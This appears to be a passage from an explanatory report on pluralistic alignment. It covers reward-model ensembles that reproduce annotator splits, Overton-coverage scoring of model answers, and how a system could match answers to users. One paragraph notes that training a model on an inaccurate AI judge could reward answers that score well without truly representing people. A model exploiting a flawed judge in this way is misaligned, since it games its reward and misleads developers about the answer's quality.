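A different population could produce the same splits, though. Suppose the 100 annotators form five groups of 20, with these rankings:

- For, Balanced, Against
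- For, Against, Balanced
- Balanced, For, Against
- Balanced, Against, For
- Against, For, Balanced

Sixty people still prefer "For" to "Balanced", "Balanced" to "Against" and "For" to "Against", but there are no longer two opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that no method can recover the true groups from such data. Their reward models reproduce the votes on each pair and may not correspond to any real group of people.

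Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models can be computationally infeasible, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. The researchers prove that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error the developer will accept. They also prove that removing reward models that represent extreme views need not add much error. In practice, they add reward models one at a time and train each to correct the remaining error.

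On four datasets, two to four reward models matched the annotators' splits better than any single reward model could, and the improvement leveled off at about six models. The comparison favors the ensemble because it considers only which answer each reward model prefers, not how strongly. On a 60–40 pair, a single model that prefers the majority's answer has a squared error of 0.16, even if its scores correctly imply a 60% chance. But a policy trained on that single model would probably give the majority's answer almost every time, so the ensemble's advantage could matter in the finished system. None of the four datasets focuses on politics, and in one of them the judgments came from models instead of people.

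### How many views an answer includes

Another option is to give everyone the same answer but judge it by how many reasonable views it includes. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 60 questions in four steps:

1. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three of the questions.
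2. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented their own perspective.
3. They voted on at least ten opinions written by other people, and the researchers used these votes to sort participants into viewpoints, separately for each question.
4. An answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held it gave an average rating of at least 4.

This avoids fixed political groups, since a person can share a viewpoint with different people on each question. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, held by 61% and 5% of participants, would score 2/6, or 0.33. If viewpoints were weighted by size, the answer would score 0.66. Each question had about 60 participants, so a viewpoint held by 5% might depend on three people's ratings.

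The eight models each covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints on average. Together they covered 69%, counting every viewpoint that at least one model covered. When viewpoints are weighted by size, answers that covered only the largest viewpoint on each question would score 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them.

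Models with higher coverage may seem more politically slanted. Across seven of the models, coverage had a correlation of −0.41 with neutrality as perceived by participants in another study. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.5, so there may be no real relationship.

Unlike maximum equal approval, the coverage score never falls when an answer includes another view. Stray and colleagues object that adding one group's view can reduce another group's approval, as PARETO found on abortion, and that long answers are harder to read. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also measuring the share of an answer's views that real people hold. In the gun control example, an answer that included all six views plus six that nobody holds would have full coverage but score only 0.5 on this second measure.

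A developer could train a model to raise coverage, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does, using an AI judge to predict how well each participant would feel represented. Such judges still make large errors. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' tests, the best judge was off by 0.66 points on average, barely better than the 0.70 from averaging the same person's ratings of other answers. It also overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet enough to move it from seventh place to second on the political questions. Training on such a judge could reward answers that score well without making the participants feel represented.

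### Choosing what each user sees

Developers who keep several reward models or policies must still decide which answer a user gets. Halpern and colleagues describe three options: the system can show several answers or combine them into one, choose the policy that fits the user's stated preferences, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. They caution that a neutral answer is often safer than any of these for highly contested issues.

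Matching answers to users requires identifying each user's group. In the running example, a user rates an answer for their own side at 0.90, one for the other side at 0.10 and "Balanced" at 0.65. Matching therefore produces higher average approval than giving everyone "Balanced" only if the system identifies the group correctly more than 69% of the time. With PARETO's averages, the threshold is about 78%.

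Even when the guess is correct, the user may see only views they already hold. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief, even without separate policies. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small number of reward models partly because extreme personalization could create echo chambers. Separate policies would also still need a shared accuracy check. In the crime example, people who doubt the police figures would otherwise get answers saying that crime rose.

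Limits on dangerous help must also be the same for everyone. If users could choose their policy and one group's policy would explain how to make a weapon, anyone could get the instructions by choosing that policy. Other decisions affect everyone at once, such as whether a social network removes a post or a city closes a street to cars. A developer with several reward models can use them to predict which groups would object to such a decision, but still has to choose whether to weight the models' scores equally, by population, or in favor of the worst-off group.
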